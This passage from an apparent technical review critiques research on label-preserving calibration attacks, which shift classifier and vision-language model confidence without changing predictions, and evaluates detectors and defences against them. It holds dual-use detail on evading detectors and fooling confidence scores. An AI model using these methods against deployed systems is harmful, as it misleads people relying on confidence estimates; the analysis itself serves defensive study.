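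FGA's average fall of 0.375 covers only the 76 nodes where it succeeded, while UGCA's average covers all 100, so the 0.375 isn't evidence that FGA is stronger when it works. In the middle column, the falls add up to 36.4 for UGCA and 28.5 for FGA. If UGCA only matched FGA on those 76 nodes, it would have to lower confidence on the other 24 by about 0.33 each. Those are probably the difficult nodes with confidence around 0.55, so they would end at about 0.22. Confidence that low would be hard to reach even with seven classes, where a uniform output has confidence 0.14, and impossible with three. UGCA was therefore probably stronger on the 76 nodes too, which could be settled by publishing the fall for each node.

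### Adding one part at a time

To find out where UGCA's strength comes from, Dang and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that compares versions of a method with and without some of its parts. They started with FGA and added the four parts in this order: the KL loss, reranking, the recovery loss and beam search. They measured ECE after each addition.

The table below gives their results for Cora with temperature scaling. The last two columns are calculated from their results for nine calibration methods on each of the three smallest networks (Citeseer, Cora and CoraML), 27 cases in total.

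| Attack | ECE on Cora, temperature scaling | Cases where ECE rose | Average change in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGA | 0.0478 | | |
| KL loss added | 0.0726 | 25 of 27 | +0.0154 |
| Reranking added | 0.0794 | 25 of 27 | +0.0067 |
| Recovery loss added | 0.0714 | 11 of 27 | −0.0027 |
| Beam search added | 0.0890 | 26 of 27 | +0.0172 |

The KL loss and beam search account for most of the increase. Reranking helps almost as often as they do, but by less than half as much. It still does better than the faults in its formula would suggest, which is consistent with many nodes starting with a margin wide enough to avoid the double-negative problem.

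The paper's text overstates the effect of reranking. It cites the rise in ECE from 0.0478 to 0.0890 on Cora as an example, but those figures compare plain FGA with the complete attack. Reranking itself raised ECE by 0.0068, from 0.0726 to 0.0794, which is about a sixth of the total increase.

On these three networks, the recovery loss lowered ECE more often than it raised it, although the text describes it as generally continuing the upward trend. The clearest case is CoraML, where ECE fell for six of the nine calibration methods. Beam search then raised ECE for all nine.

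Beam search also raised ECE for every calibration method on PubMed, Physics and OGBN-Arxiv. On PubMed with temperature scaling, FGA produced an ECE of 0.0743, and the version with the KL loss, reranking and recovery produced 0.0737. Adding beam search raised it to 0.1347.

### Why recovery might weaken the attack

Without beam search, the attack follows a single graph, so each recovery sets back the whole attack. If restoring the class leaves confidence higher than it was before the flip, and the attack hasn't saved the earlier graph, its result is worse than if it had stopped there.

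A failed recovery does less harm with beam search, because the search can continue from another graph. The recovery loss might therefore be harmful alone but useful with beam search. Adding both beam search and the recovery loss to the version with reranking raised ECE in 25 of the 27 cases, but beam search might have raised it more without the recovery loss. Dang and colleagues did not test reranking and beam search without the recovery loss. On Cora with temperature scaling, for example, the full attack reached an ECE of 0.0890, so the recovery loss helped there only if the attack would have reached a lower ECE without it.

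### Combinations that nobody tested

The attack has four parts that can each be on or off, which gives 16 possible combinations. The ablation covers five of them and adds the parts in a fixed order, so each part's measured effect depends on the parts already included.

The ablation tests reranking only with the KL loss, so it can't show whether reranking would fix the original margin objective. Reranking might correct more flips with the margin objective, because the KL loss should already prevent some flips near a tie, which the margin objective doesn't do.

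The experiments don't include a version with beam search but no reranking. Reranking's gain of 0.0067 was measured in an attack that follows only one graph, so it could be larger or smaller in the complete attack, which tries several edges at each step.

Removing only reranking from the complete attack in one test, and only the recovery loss in another, would separate most of these effects. A third test could replace reranking with a simpler safeguard, such as running the model on a shortlist of edges and dropping those that flip the predicted class. Without that comparison, the ablation shows that reranking is better than no safeguard, but not that its formula is a good one.

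### ECE doesn't count label flips

Dang and colleagues introduced reranking to prevent label flips, but they don't report how many flips it prevented in the ablation. A rise in ECE could therefore mean that fewer runs failed, or that the same runs succeeded and lowered confidence further.

Suppose a calibrated model classifies ten nodes, all with the same confidence. One attack lowers confidence by 0.20 on five nodes and fails on the other five. Another lowers it by 0.10 on all ten. The average fall is 0.10 in both cases, and so is the ECE if all ten predictions stay in one bin, even though the first attack fails on half the nodes.

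The success counts from the 100-node comparison don't isolate the effects of reranking and recovery, because they cover only FGA and the complete attack. The rise from 76 to 100 could be due to the KL loss, reranking, recovery, beam search or some mixture. Reporting the number of flips and failed runs for each version of the attack would show whether reranking and recovery help keep the predicted class fixed.

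ECE can also fall during a successful underconfidence attack. If a model starts out slightly overconfident, lowering its confidence at first brings confidence closer to accuracy. The ablation doesn't list ECE before the attack, but a separate table for overconfidence attacks gives 0.045 for Cora with temperature scaling. FGA's 0.0478 is barely higher. With matrix scaling, a more flexible correction, ECE was 0.052 before an attack and 0.0441 after FGA. The two tables may not use identical models, but the figures show why a small change in ECE is a poor guide to how far confidence has moved.

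### The ECE values are surprisingly small

UGCA lowered confidence by 0.364 on average in the 100-node comparison, but its ECE on Cora with temperature scaling was only 0.089. These figures are hard to reconcile if both describe the same attack and ECE was computed in the standard way.

Standard ECE is never smaller than the gap between overall accuracy and average confidence. In a well-calibrated model, that gap starts close to zero. Lowering average confidence by 0.364 without changing any predicted class should therefore produce an ECE above 0.3, but every value in the ablation is well below that.

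The likeliest explanation is that the ablation uses class-wise ECE, the version in the paper's proofs. Suppose a calibrated model has C classes and an attack lowers average confidence by r. Class-wise ECE registers the missing probability in the predicted classes and the extra probability in the others, then divides by the number of classes. The result is roughly

2r / C

For r = 0.364, this gives 0.104 with Cora's seven classes and 0.018 with OGBN-Arxiv's 40. The complete attack produced measured values between 0.066 and 0.125 on Cora for eight of the nine calibration methods, and between 0.011 and 0.027 on OGBN-Arxiv. A much smaller edge budget in the ablation could also produce low values, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the values are so much lower with 40 classes.

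If the table does use class-wise ECE, the changes in confidence are larger than the changes in ECE. Reranking's ECE gain of 0.0068 on Cora would correspond to an extra fall of roughly 0.024 in average confidence. The low ECE on OGBN-Arxiv would also not mean that the attack hardly worked there.

### No ablation for overconfidence

Dang and colleagues tested the complete overconfidence attack on the four main citation networks with five calibration methods. ECE rose in 13 of the 20 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in one, although they describe the attack as consistently effective. On PubMed with CaGCN, a calibration method that uses the graph's edges, ECE fell from 0.130 to 0.088. Raising confidence improves calibration when a model starts out underconfident, so the attack may still have raised confidence in the cases where ECE fell.

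There is no version of this experiment without reranking or recovery. Both should matter less here than in an underconfidence attack, because the predicted class flips less often.

### How far to trust the small differences

The ablation gives one number for each version, with no standard deviations, and the description of the experiments mentions no repeated runs. Comparisons of methods on these datasets often average 75 or 100 runs with different data splits and starting weights. Cora has 2,708 papers, so the test set here contains only about 340. A different split could change both the trained model and the nodes under attack.

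The 27 cases above can't replace repeated experiments. Calibration methods tested on the same dataset probably share a split, and most of them correct the same trained GCN, so a quirk of one split could affect all nine results. Still, reranking raised ECE for at least eight of the nine methods on each of the three networks, so a small real gain is a more likely explanation than chance. The recovery loss showed no such pattern. It raised ECE for four methods on Citeseer, four on Cora and three on CoraML, and many of the changes were below 0.005 in either direction.

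## How the label constraint changes measured attack strength

An attack that must keep the predicted class will fail on some inputs, and researchers must decide how to count those failures. Their choice can change the attack's reported strength by more than half. The constraint also caps the expected calibration error at a level that depends on the attack's direction and the model's accuracy.

### Three ways to score a flip

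Suppose an underconfidence attack runs on five inputs, and the model classifies all but E correctly.

| Input | Confidence before | Last state with the original class | Original class's probability at the end | Predicted class at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.55 | Same |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Same |
| C | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Same |
| D | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Changed |
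| E | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.25 | Changed |

On D, the attack made one acceptable change and flipped the class with the next. On E, the first change flipped it. The average fall in confidence depends on what happens to these two inputs:

| Scoring rule | Falls that count | Average fall |
|---|---|---|
| A flip is a failure and counts as zero | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.22 |
| The last valid state replaces a flipped one | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.10, 0 | 0.24 |
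| Flipped inputs drop out of the average | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.37 |
| The constraint is ignored | 0.40, 0.40, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.34 |

The second rule best describes what an attacker can do, because an attacker who has saved the earlier state can always return to it. The first rule discards the useful change to D, but it suits a single-step attack such as ACE, which has no intermediate state to return to.

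Dropping the flipped inputs gives the highest figure, even higher than ignoring the constraint. It also rewards an attack for flipping inputs. If the attack had flipped C as well, the average over the remaining two would rise to 0.40, even though the attack would be worse at its task. The dropped inputs are usually the difficult ones with thin margins.

The random search of Obadinma and colleagues follows the second rule automatically, since it accepts only images that keep their class. The 100-node comparison of graph attacks doesn't specify a rule, so its averages are hard to interpret.

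### Why accuracy under attack reveals nothing

If every input keeps its predicted class, accuracy can't change, so researchers can't use the drop in accuracy, their usual measure of an adversarial attack's strength. Under the second rule, accuracy in the example is 80% whether the attack lowers confidence by 0.24 on average or returns all five inputs unchanged.

Unchanged accuracy therefore isn't evidence that an attack is strong or that a model is robust. A change in accuracy, however, shows that the attack broke the constraint or that the set of inputs changed. For example, dropping D and E raises accuracy to 100% without changing any predictions.

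### How high ECE can go

Let q be the model's accuracy and K the number of classes. The label constraint fixes q, so the attacker can change only the confidence term in each gap between accuracy and confidence in the ECE formula.

A complete underconfidence attack brings every output as close to uniform as it can while leaving the original class just ahead. Confidence is then about 1/K for every input. All the predictions fall into one bin with accuracy q, so

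ECE = |q − 1/K|

A complete overconfidence attack raises every confidence to 1. Again there is one bin, and

ECE = 1 − q

The maximum miscalibration attack, which Obadinma and colleagues designed, combines the two. It lowers confidence when the model is right and raises it when the model is wrong. The right predictions, a share q of the total, end in a bin with accuracy 1 and confidence 1/K. The wrong ones end in a bin with accuracy 0 and confidence 1. Then

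ECE = q · (1 − 1/K) + (1 − q) · 1 = 1 − q/K

This last value is an upper limit on ECE for any attack that keeps the predicted classes. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so ECE can't exceed the average distance between each prediction's confidence and its correctness (1 if right, 0 if wrong). That distance is at most 1 − 1/K for a right prediction and 1 for a wrong one.

The first two values are the ECE when the attack succeeds completely on every input, but they are not strict ceilings, because a partial attack can exceed them. For example, an underconfidence attack that works on correct predictions but fails on confident wrong ones does part of what the maximum attack does.

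Without the label constraint, an attacker could make every prediction wrong with full confidence, for an ECE of 1. With 100 classes and 88.1% accuracy, the constraint lowers this theoretical maximum only to 0.991. In practice, Obadinma and colleagues found that their attacks caused more miscalibration than the original Square Attack, which tries to change the class. This is probably because an attack aimed only at producing a wrong class can stop as soon as it gets one, often at low confidence.

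### The image results of 2024

Obadinma and colleagues tested these attacks on two kinds of image classifier that were standard at the time, ResNet-50 and the Vision Transformer (ViT). Each attack ran on 500 test images with a pixel limit of 0.05. These are the black-box results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, where the model's accuracy was 0.881:

| Attack | ECE if complete | Measured ECE | Average confidence | Mean queries | Median queries |
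|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.052 | 0.916 | | |
| Underconfidence | 0.871 | 0.540 | 0.465 | 74.3 | 42.7 |
| Overconfidence | 0.119 | 0.124 | 0.996 | 16.0 | 1.0 |
| Maximum miscalibration | 0.991 | 0.606 | 0.502 | 72.9 | 41.5 |

The overconfidence attack reached its ceiling, but the ceiling was low. Its median of one query suggests that many images were already close to full confidence. (The measured value is 0.005 above 1 − q. Rounding could explain this, or a few right predictions that ended below full confidence.)

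ECE fell in four of the six combinations of network and dataset, as it did in some of the graph experiments. The ViT's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 0.935, so its overconfidence ceiling was 0.065, and its ECE was already 0.064 before the attack. The attack used about 525 queries per image and raised average confidence from 0.882 to 0.974, while ECE fell to 0.043.

The underconfidence attack has an ECE well above 0.416, the difference between accuracy (0.881) and average confidence (0.465), so some bins must have been overconfident. This is probably because many wrong predictions started with low confidence and ended even lower, in bins where hardly any predictions were right.

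### Why the maximum attack stopped at 0.606

Obadinma and colleagues attribute the gap between 0.606 and the theoretical limit to the small number of rounds. The stopping rule described earlier is a better explanation for CIFAR-100, because it ends the search on a right prediction near a two-way tie, with confidence around 0.5 if the other classes have little probability. If every right prediction ends at 0.5 and every wrong one at 1, then

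ECE = q · 0.5 + (1 − q) = 1 − q/2

This is the limit for a model with only two classes, and it is about 0.56 for q = 0.881. The measured value is somewhat higher because in some ties the third and fourth classes also kept some probability, which takes confidence below 0.5. An ECE of 0.606 would require an average confidence of about 0.45 on correct predictions.

The query counts are consistent with this explanation. The median was 41.5 queries out of a possible 1,000, and ECE had begun to level off by 500 rounds. Allowing more rounds would not change the result for an image on which the search had already stopped.

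The other datasets give a more mixed picture:

| Network and dataset | Theoretical limit | Value at two-way ties | Measured ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.606 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.616 |
| ResNet-50, Caltech-101 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.397 |
| ViT, Caltech-101 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.415 |
| ResNet-50, traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.419 |
| ViT, traffic signs | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.519 |

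On Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of objects, both networks stayed well below the value for two-way ties, which means many images can't have reached a tie. The limit on rounds or pixel changes probably did matter there. But removing those limits would bring the attack only to about 0.52 if most images then stopped at a two-way tie. Getting close to 0.99 would take a different objective, such as the distance from a uniform output, and a search that doesn't stop at a tie.

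### A theorem that points the wrong way

Obadinma and colleagues note that overconfidence attacks do more harm to less accurate models, which follows from the ceiling of 1 − q. Dang and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Their Theorem 4.1 gives the ECE after a complete attack as

overconfidence: ((K − 2) · q + 1) / K

underconfidence: q − 1/K

Both expressions rise with accuracy if there are more than two classes, and Dang and colleagues conclude that more accurate models are more vulnerable to both attacks.

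A perfect classifier is a counterexample to the first formula. If a model is always right and an attack raises its confidence to 1, its confidence equals its accuracy and ECE is zero, but with seven classes the formula gives 6/7, or about 0.86.

The mistake is in how the proof counts. It uses class-wise ECE, which examines each class's probability separately. After a complete overconfidence attack, the probability of class k is 1 for the inputs that the model assigns to k and 0 for all the others. The definition then requires two counts:

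1. Among the inputs assigned to k, how many belong to another class?
2. Among the inputs assigned to other classes, how many really belong to k?

Both are counts of errors, but for the second, the proof uses the number of inputs that the model correctly assigned to other classes. An accurate model has many of those, so the formula's value increases with accuracy.

With the right count, each wrong prediction appears twice, once for the class the model chose and once for the class it missed. The corrected value is

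class-wise ECE = 2(1 − q) / K

For example, suppose a model with the classes cat, dog and toad gets nine of ten animals right and labels the other, a cat, as a dog. After the attack, the error is 0.1 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0 for toad, which averages to 0.067. The corrected formula also gives 0.067, but the theorem gives 0.63.

The corrected class-wise value shrinks as the number of classes K grows, and the standard value of 1 − q doesn't depend on K, so the claim that overconfidence damage grows with K is also false.

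### Checking the theorem against the measurements

Dang and colleagues' own results for the overconfidence attack also contradict the formula. Each cell shows ECE before and after the attack for one calibration method. Vector scaling adjusts each class's raw score separately, and DCGC changes the weights of the graph's edges.

| Dataset | Temperature scaling | Vector scaling | Matrix scaling | CaGCN | DCGC |
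|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.045 → 0.070 | 0.029 → 0.057 | 0.052 → 0.066 | 0.019 → 0.053 | 0.047 → 0.041 |
| CoraML | 0.016 → 0.033 | 0.016 → 0.031 | 0.023 → 0.040 | 0.019 → 0.033 | 0.018 → 0.018 |
| PubMed | 0.055 → 0.062 | 0.042 → 0.075 | 0.010 → 0.042 | 0.130 → 0.088 | 0.055 → 0.045 |
| Citeseer | 0.047 → 0.041 | 0.040 → 0.064 | 0.032 → 0.031 | 0.034 → 0.061 | 0.054 → 0.039 |

The paper doesn't report the model's accuracy on Cora. If it was 0.88, the theorem would give an ECE of 0.77 for Cora's seven classes, while the measured values are between 0.041 and 0.070. A different accuracy wouldn't remove the mismatch, because the theorem assumes that accuracy is at least 1/K, and the lowest ECE it can then give for seven classes is 0.245.

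At the same accuracy, the corrected class-wise value is 0.034 and the standard ECE would be 0.12. The measurements lie between the two. They could be class-wise values for a model with an accuracy between about 76% and 86%, or standard values for an attack that didn't raise every confidence to 1. Publishing the accuracy and the type of ECE would show which explanation is correct.

The underconfidence half of the theorem is correct for standard ECE, where underconfidence can cause more calibration error in a more accurate model, but wrong for the class-wise version that the proof supposedly uses. When every class has probability 1/K on every input, class-wise ECE compares 1/K with the share of inputs that belong to each class. If the classes are equally common, these match and class-wise ECE is zero, whatever the accuracy.

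This means that class-wise ECE can fall as an underconfidence attack gets stronger. Take a model with seven equally common classes and 88% accuracy within each predicted class, and suppose it also predicts each class equally often:

| Output after the attack | Standard ECE | Class-wise ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 for the predicted class, 0.10 for each other class | 0.48 | 0.137 |
| Almost exactly uniform | 0.74 | 0 |

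In the first row, the predicted class has its own bin, so its missing probability counts as an error. In the second row, all seven probabilities share a bin and the errors cancel. Average confidence would be a safer measure of an underconfidence attack, because it always falls when the attack gets stronger.

### How much the true labels help

The maximum attack requires knowing whether each prediction is correct. The pseudocode of Obadinma and colleagues takes the true label as an input and compares it with the predicted class to choose the attack's direction. An evaluator with a labelled test set can supply the true label, but a real attacker often can't.

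When the model is accurate, knowing the true labels helps an attacker raise ECE only a little. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, an attacker who assumes that every prediction is correct will choose the right direction 88% of the time. The complete maximum attack produces a higher ECE than the complete underconfidence attack by (1 − q)(1 + 1/K), where q is accuracy and K is the number of classes. This difference is 0.12 for the same model, and the measured difference was 0.066.

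A third attack in the same study needs no labels and moves each image's confidence towards a random target. If this made confidence random and unrelated to correctness, ECE would be about 0.39. The measured ECE was 0.558, higher than the underconfidence attack achieved. The printed stopping rule may explain this. It requires the confidence to equal the target exactly, which would almost never happen, so the attack would overshoot and continue in the same direction. Images with low initial confidence are more often misclassified, and they are also more likely to get a target above that confidence. The attack would then behave like a crude version of the maximum attack that uses the model's own confidence instead of labels. The released code may use a different rule.

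### Using the model's confidence as a guide

*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tests that substitution deliberately. A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. The attacker changes each pixel value by at most 8/255 and must keep the whole written answer identical. With labels, the attack lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones. Without labels, it lowers confidence that was high on the original image and raises confidence that was low.

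The researchers attacked four models on three sets of questions, using 500 right and 500 wrong answers for each pairing of model and question set. They measured seven confidence scores, including the probability of the answer's words and the outputs of small classifiers trained on the model's internal states. Only two scores had separate reference data for deciding what counts as high confidence, so the researchers tested the attack without labels on those two.

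These results use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a completely reversed ranking. An attack that lowered every score by the same amount would raise the ECE of a calibrated model but leave AUROC unchanged, so the results aren't comparable with the ECE figures above.

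| Model | Before the attack | Attack with labels | Attack without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-2B | 0.724–0.797 | 0.000–0.016 | 0.291–0.391 |
| Molmo2-4B | 0.780–0.795 | 0.000–0.039 | 0.287–0.367 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 0.745–0.828 | 0.000–0.020 | 0.304–0.354 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.733–0.774 | 0.008–0.086 | 0.362–0.435 |

Each range covers the median scores on the three question sets. The ranking is almost completely reversed with labels and is still worse than chance in every case without them.

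A simple model shows why the guess works. Suppose a share s of the right answers have high confidence and the same share of the wrong answers have low confidence. If the attack moves every high score to the bottom of the range and every low score to the top, AUROC becomes 1 − s, counting ties as half. The better the original scores separate right answers from wrong ones, the lower the attack pushes AUROC. A guess that is right 70% of the time gives 0.30, and perfect labels give 0.

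### Holding a whole answer fixed

The attack keeps the answer fixed in three steps:

1. During the search, each word or word fragment of the answer must have a raw score at least 1 above its strongest rival.
2. The search may pass through images that break this rule, but it can return only an image that obeys it.
3. The researchers save the final image with ordinary 8-bit colours, generate the answer again, and compare it byte for byte with the original.

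The third step matters most because it tests the file the attacker would submit. The answers were identical for 11,959 of 12,000 items. The test covers only greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word or fragment, so a system that samples its answers could still produce a different answer.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues combine two of the scoring rules described earlier. They drop the 41 items whose answers changed, which are too few to matter, and they keep the original score for any item where the search finds no acceptable image that moves the score in the harmful direction. The second rule matters much more. With the required lead of 1, it applied in 39.1% of cases, and leaving those cases out lowered the median AUROC by a further 0.138.

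But the 39.1% doesn't fit the headline results. If that share of the right answers and the same share of the wrong answers kept their original scores, the attack would leave about 15% of all pairs unaffected. With an original AUROC of 0.75, those pairs alone would contribute about 0.11 to the AUROC after the attack, yet every median in the column for the attack with labels is below 0.09. A median below 0.09 also couldn't fall by 0.138. The headline figures probably come from a version that chose the most harmful of several images for each item and required only that each part of the answer remained the top-ranked choice. The final check still applies to that version, so the answers stayed the same, but its figures overstate what the attack achieves with the safety margin.

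### Stricter constraints

Even when the answer stays the same, the probabilities of the unchosen words can change. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore repeated the attack with a limit on how much the full probability distribution could change at each position, measured by KL divergence. With a limit of 0.2, one of the internal classifiers still showed 62% of the original effect on average, and its AUROC was still below chance in all twelve combinations. With a limit of 0.05, 36% of the effect remained. Part of the attack's strength therefore came from changes that can't be detected by checking only the answer.

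Longer answers also make the constraint stricter. When answers were about ninety tokens long, only about 3% of the attack's steps preserved them. The attack still pushed the scores of two internal classifiers below chance on Gemma and Molmo, to 0.38–0.43. On InternVL and LLaVA, the scores fell from 0.62–0.70 to 0.58–0.62. Preserving the answer was similarly difficult for all four models, so that doesn't explain the difference, and the researchers found no other property that did.

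One experiment removed the requirement to preserve the first model's answer. The attacker targeted a second model that scored the first model's answers, with only query access to it. Removing the constraint changed the final AUROC by at most 0.033. The effect was probably small because the answer and the confidence score came from different networks.

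## How detectors and defences fare when the class is held fixed

Detectors built for ordinary attacks usually do worse against attacks that keep the predicted class fixed, though some still work well. Several defences reduce the damage, but those with the best scores were tested against attacks that were not designed to evade them. A certificate avoids that problem by bounding what any attack can do, but only for small changes to the input.

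### Detectors of ordinary attacks

Obadinma and colleagues tried three published detectors on attacks against ResNet-50. LID estimates the number of directions in which an image's neighbours spread out inside the network. Another detector measures how far the image's internal representation is from the nearest class average, using the Mahalanobis distance to account for the spread of the class. SpectralDefense looks for unusual frequencies in the image itself. Each detector feeds its measurements to a simple classifier that separates clean images from attacked ones.

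The scores below are AUROC values out of 100. Here AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 50.

| Dataset and detector | Square Attack, ordinary | Under-confidence | Over-confidence | PGD, ordinary | Under-confidence | Over-confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, LID | 90.1 | 54.2 | 63.9 | 93.7 | 64.5 | 88.7 |
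| CIFAR-100, Mahalanobis | 99.8 | 90.2 | 78.1 | 99.3 | 83.1 | 96.7 |
| CIFAR-100, Spectral | 100 | 70.5 | 52.3 | 100 | 74.9 | 94.2 |
| Caltech-101, LID | 70.2 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 84.8 | 53.6 | 89.1 |
| Caltech-101, Mahalanobis | 88.9 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 91.6 | 60.1 | 90.6 |
| Caltech-101, Spectral | 98.0 | 59.1 | 51.8 | 93.4 | 67.8 | 93.7 |
| Traffic signs, LID | 86.3 | 71.4 | 72.5 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 94.6 |
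| Traffic signs, Mahalanobis | 95.5 | 83.7 | 74.4 | 100 | 94.6 | 97.9 |
| Traffic signs, Spectral | 99.1 | 83.0 | 50.4 | 99.4 | 94.8 | 99.0 |

The study makes 54 comparisons between an ordinary attack and a version that keeps the class, including those for the maximum miscalibration attack. AUROC fell in 52 of them. The two exceptions are white-box overconfidence attacks on Caltech-101.

White-box attacks on traffic signs were much easier to detect than black-box ones. Seven of the nine detection scores for the class-preserving white-box versions were above 90, while no black-box version scored above 86. White-box overconfidence attacks were also easy to detect on the other datasets, probably because they discard only 20% of each update. The underconfidence version discards 95%, so it leaves much less of the ordinary attack's pattern in the image.

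The near-chance scores for the black-box overconfidence attack are less serious than they appear. The median attack took one query on all three datasets, so at least half the images contain no more than one altered square. Many of these images already had confidence close to 1, so failing to detect them matters little. The attack did more harm on CIFAR-100, where ECE rose from 0.052 to 0.124, than on the other two datasets, where ECE changed by about 0.01 or less.

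The underconfidence attack is the more serious case because it raised ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.540. LID was nearly useless against it, but the Mahalanobis detector scored 90.2. Even that may not be good enough in practice, because the detector classified 80.5% of the images correctly, down from 98.9% for the ordinary attack. If its error rate is the same for attacked and clean images, and one image in 1,000 is an attack, it will raise about 240 false alarms for every attack it catches. Obadinma and colleagues also chose the LID and Mahalanobis settings that worked best in each case, which a defender facing an unknown attack couldn't do.

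Looking at the model's explanation may not help either. Obadinma and colleagues used GradCAM, which highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a prediction, on images whose confidence had moved by at least ten percentage points. Judging by eye, they found that the highlighted regions barely changed, especially after overconfidence attacks. They take this as a sign that the attacks act mainly on the network's final layer.

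### Recalibration and adversarial training

The same study tested nine defences against the maximum miscalibration attack. These are the results for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE before attack | ECE after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.881 | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Multi-domain temperature scaling | 0.880 | 0.068 | 0.617 |
| Splines | 0.876 | 0.020 | 0.681 |
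| DCA | 0.866 | 0.049 | 0.604 |
| SAM | 0.882 | 0.033 | 0.609 |
| Adversarial training | 0.790 | 0.035 | 0.431 |
| Training on class-preserving attacks | 0.842 | 0.048 | 0.504 |
| AAA | 0.880 | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 0.880 | 0.051 | 0.218 |

Temperature scaling improves calibration on clean images but can't undo a near tie between classes. Suppose an attack leaves two classes with probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495. Halving the temperature, which sharpens every prediction, moves them only to 0.51 and 0.49. The multi-domain version learns different temperatures for clean images, underconfidence attacks and overconfidence attacks, then predicts which one to use for each image. This requires recognising the attack, and Obadinma and colleagues attribute the method's poor results partly to the difficulty of that task.

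Splines fit a flexible curve that converts the model's confidence into a better-calibrated value. They gave the worst result here but did well elsewhere, with an ECE of 0.104 after the attack on Caltech-101. Training with DCA, which penalises a gap between confidence and accuracy, or with SAM, which favours network weights whose neighbours also have a low loss, made little difference.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, reduced the damage but lowered accuracy by nine percentage points. Obadinma and colleagues also tried training only on underconfidence and overconfidence examples that keep the predicted class. This lowered accuracy less but protected the model less, both here and in the corresponding tests on Caltech-101 and traffic signs, probably because the class-preserving examples are milder. Ordinary adversarial training used a pixel limit of 0.1, twice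 the attacker's, while the class-preserving version used 0.05 and discarded most of each underconfidence update.

Three models from a public leaderboard of robust classifiers had an ECE of 0.209 to 0.248 after the attack. However, their accuracy was only 62% to 69%, and their ECE was already 0.137 to 0.190 on clean images.

Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, found the same trade-off. They extended the ACE attack to four versions, which raise or lower the probability of either the true class or the predicted class without changing the prediction. The table gives the highest error that any of the four caused, measured with a variant of ECE that puts equal numbers of predictions in each bin. The pixel limit was 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 2/255 for ImageNet.

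| Dataset | Training | Error before attack | Highest error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 0.031 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 0.207 | 0.256 |
| ImageNet | Standard | 0.037 | 0.472 |
| ImageNet | Adversarial | 0.090 | 0.135 |

On ImageNet, adversarial training more than doubled the error on clean images, but attacks could then increase it only slightly. It did much more harm on CIFAR-10, where the adversarially trained model was worse calibrated without an attack than the standard model was under the strongest one. Both adversarially trained models were underconfident before any attack, so raising confidence in the predicted class reduced the ImageNet model's calibration error from 0.090 to 0.009.

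### The two defences with the lowest scores

AAA ("adversarial attack against attackers") slightly alters the model's raw scores to send a black-box search in the wrong direction. This hinders the search but doesn't make the network itself less sensitive. An attacker who had the network's gradients, or knew about the alteration and could correct for it, might do much better, but the comparison uses only the ordinary black-box attack.

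Compression scaling, which Obadinma and colleagues designed for calibration attacks, squeezes all confidence scores into the top of the range. With three of the 15 confidence bins as the target range, their description amounts to

new confidence = 0.8 + 0.2 · old confidence

so 0.50 becomes 0.90 and 0.95 becomes 0.99. To produce these values, the method picks a separate temperature for each image. For the near tie above, it would need a temperature of about 0.009.

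A simple calculation shows why compression lowers ECE. Suppose the attack leaves every correct prediction with a confidence of 0.5 and every wrong one with a confidence of 1. For the Vision Transformer on CIFAR-100, whose accuracy is 0.938, compression would reduce ECE from 0.53 to 0.16. The measured ECE was 0.616 without the defence and 0.137 with it.

But compression doesn't restore the information the attack destroyed, because it preserves the order of the scores. The wrong predictions in this example still have higher confidence than the right ones. Obadinma and colleagues suggest that a user could still filter out the images with the lowest scores, assuming the attack leaves much of the original order intact. After a complete attack, that filter would remove correct predictions first. The low ECE comes largely from giving high confidence to every prediction of an accurate model, and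 the same rule would make an inaccurate model badly overconfident.

The attacker probably didn't see the compressed scores either. Otherwise, the predicted class would always have led by at least 0.6, and an underconfidence search would never have reached its stopping point of 0.01. Yet the median attack on ResNet-50 took 39 queries, almost the same as without the defence. Compression scaling may therefore have corrected images that the attacker had prepared for the undefended model.

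### When the defended model sees a different class

An attack that keeps the predicted class fixed on its target model can still change it on another. Obadinma and colleagues built underconfidence attacks against the Vision Transformer, then tested the attacked images on an ensemble that averages the Vision Transformer's output with ResNet-50's. The white-box version lowered the ensemble's average confidence from 0.920 to 0.637 but raised its ECE only from 0.028 to 0.048.

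ECE rose only slightly because confidence and accuracy fell together, not because the ensemble resisted the attack. The study also reports the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) error, a calibration measure that is never smaller than the gap between accuracy and average confidence. It was 0.015 before the attack and 0.014 after, so accuracy must have been at least 0.905 before and at most 0.651 after. The attack therefore changed the predicted class on at least a quarter of the images.

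For the black-box version, the same calculation gives a drop in accuracy of at least 11 percentage points. An ensemble can therefore make an attack visible to anyone who monitors accuracy, as long as the attacker doesn't know about the other network. An attacker who knew about it could impose the label constraint on the ensemble.

### Calibration methods for graphs

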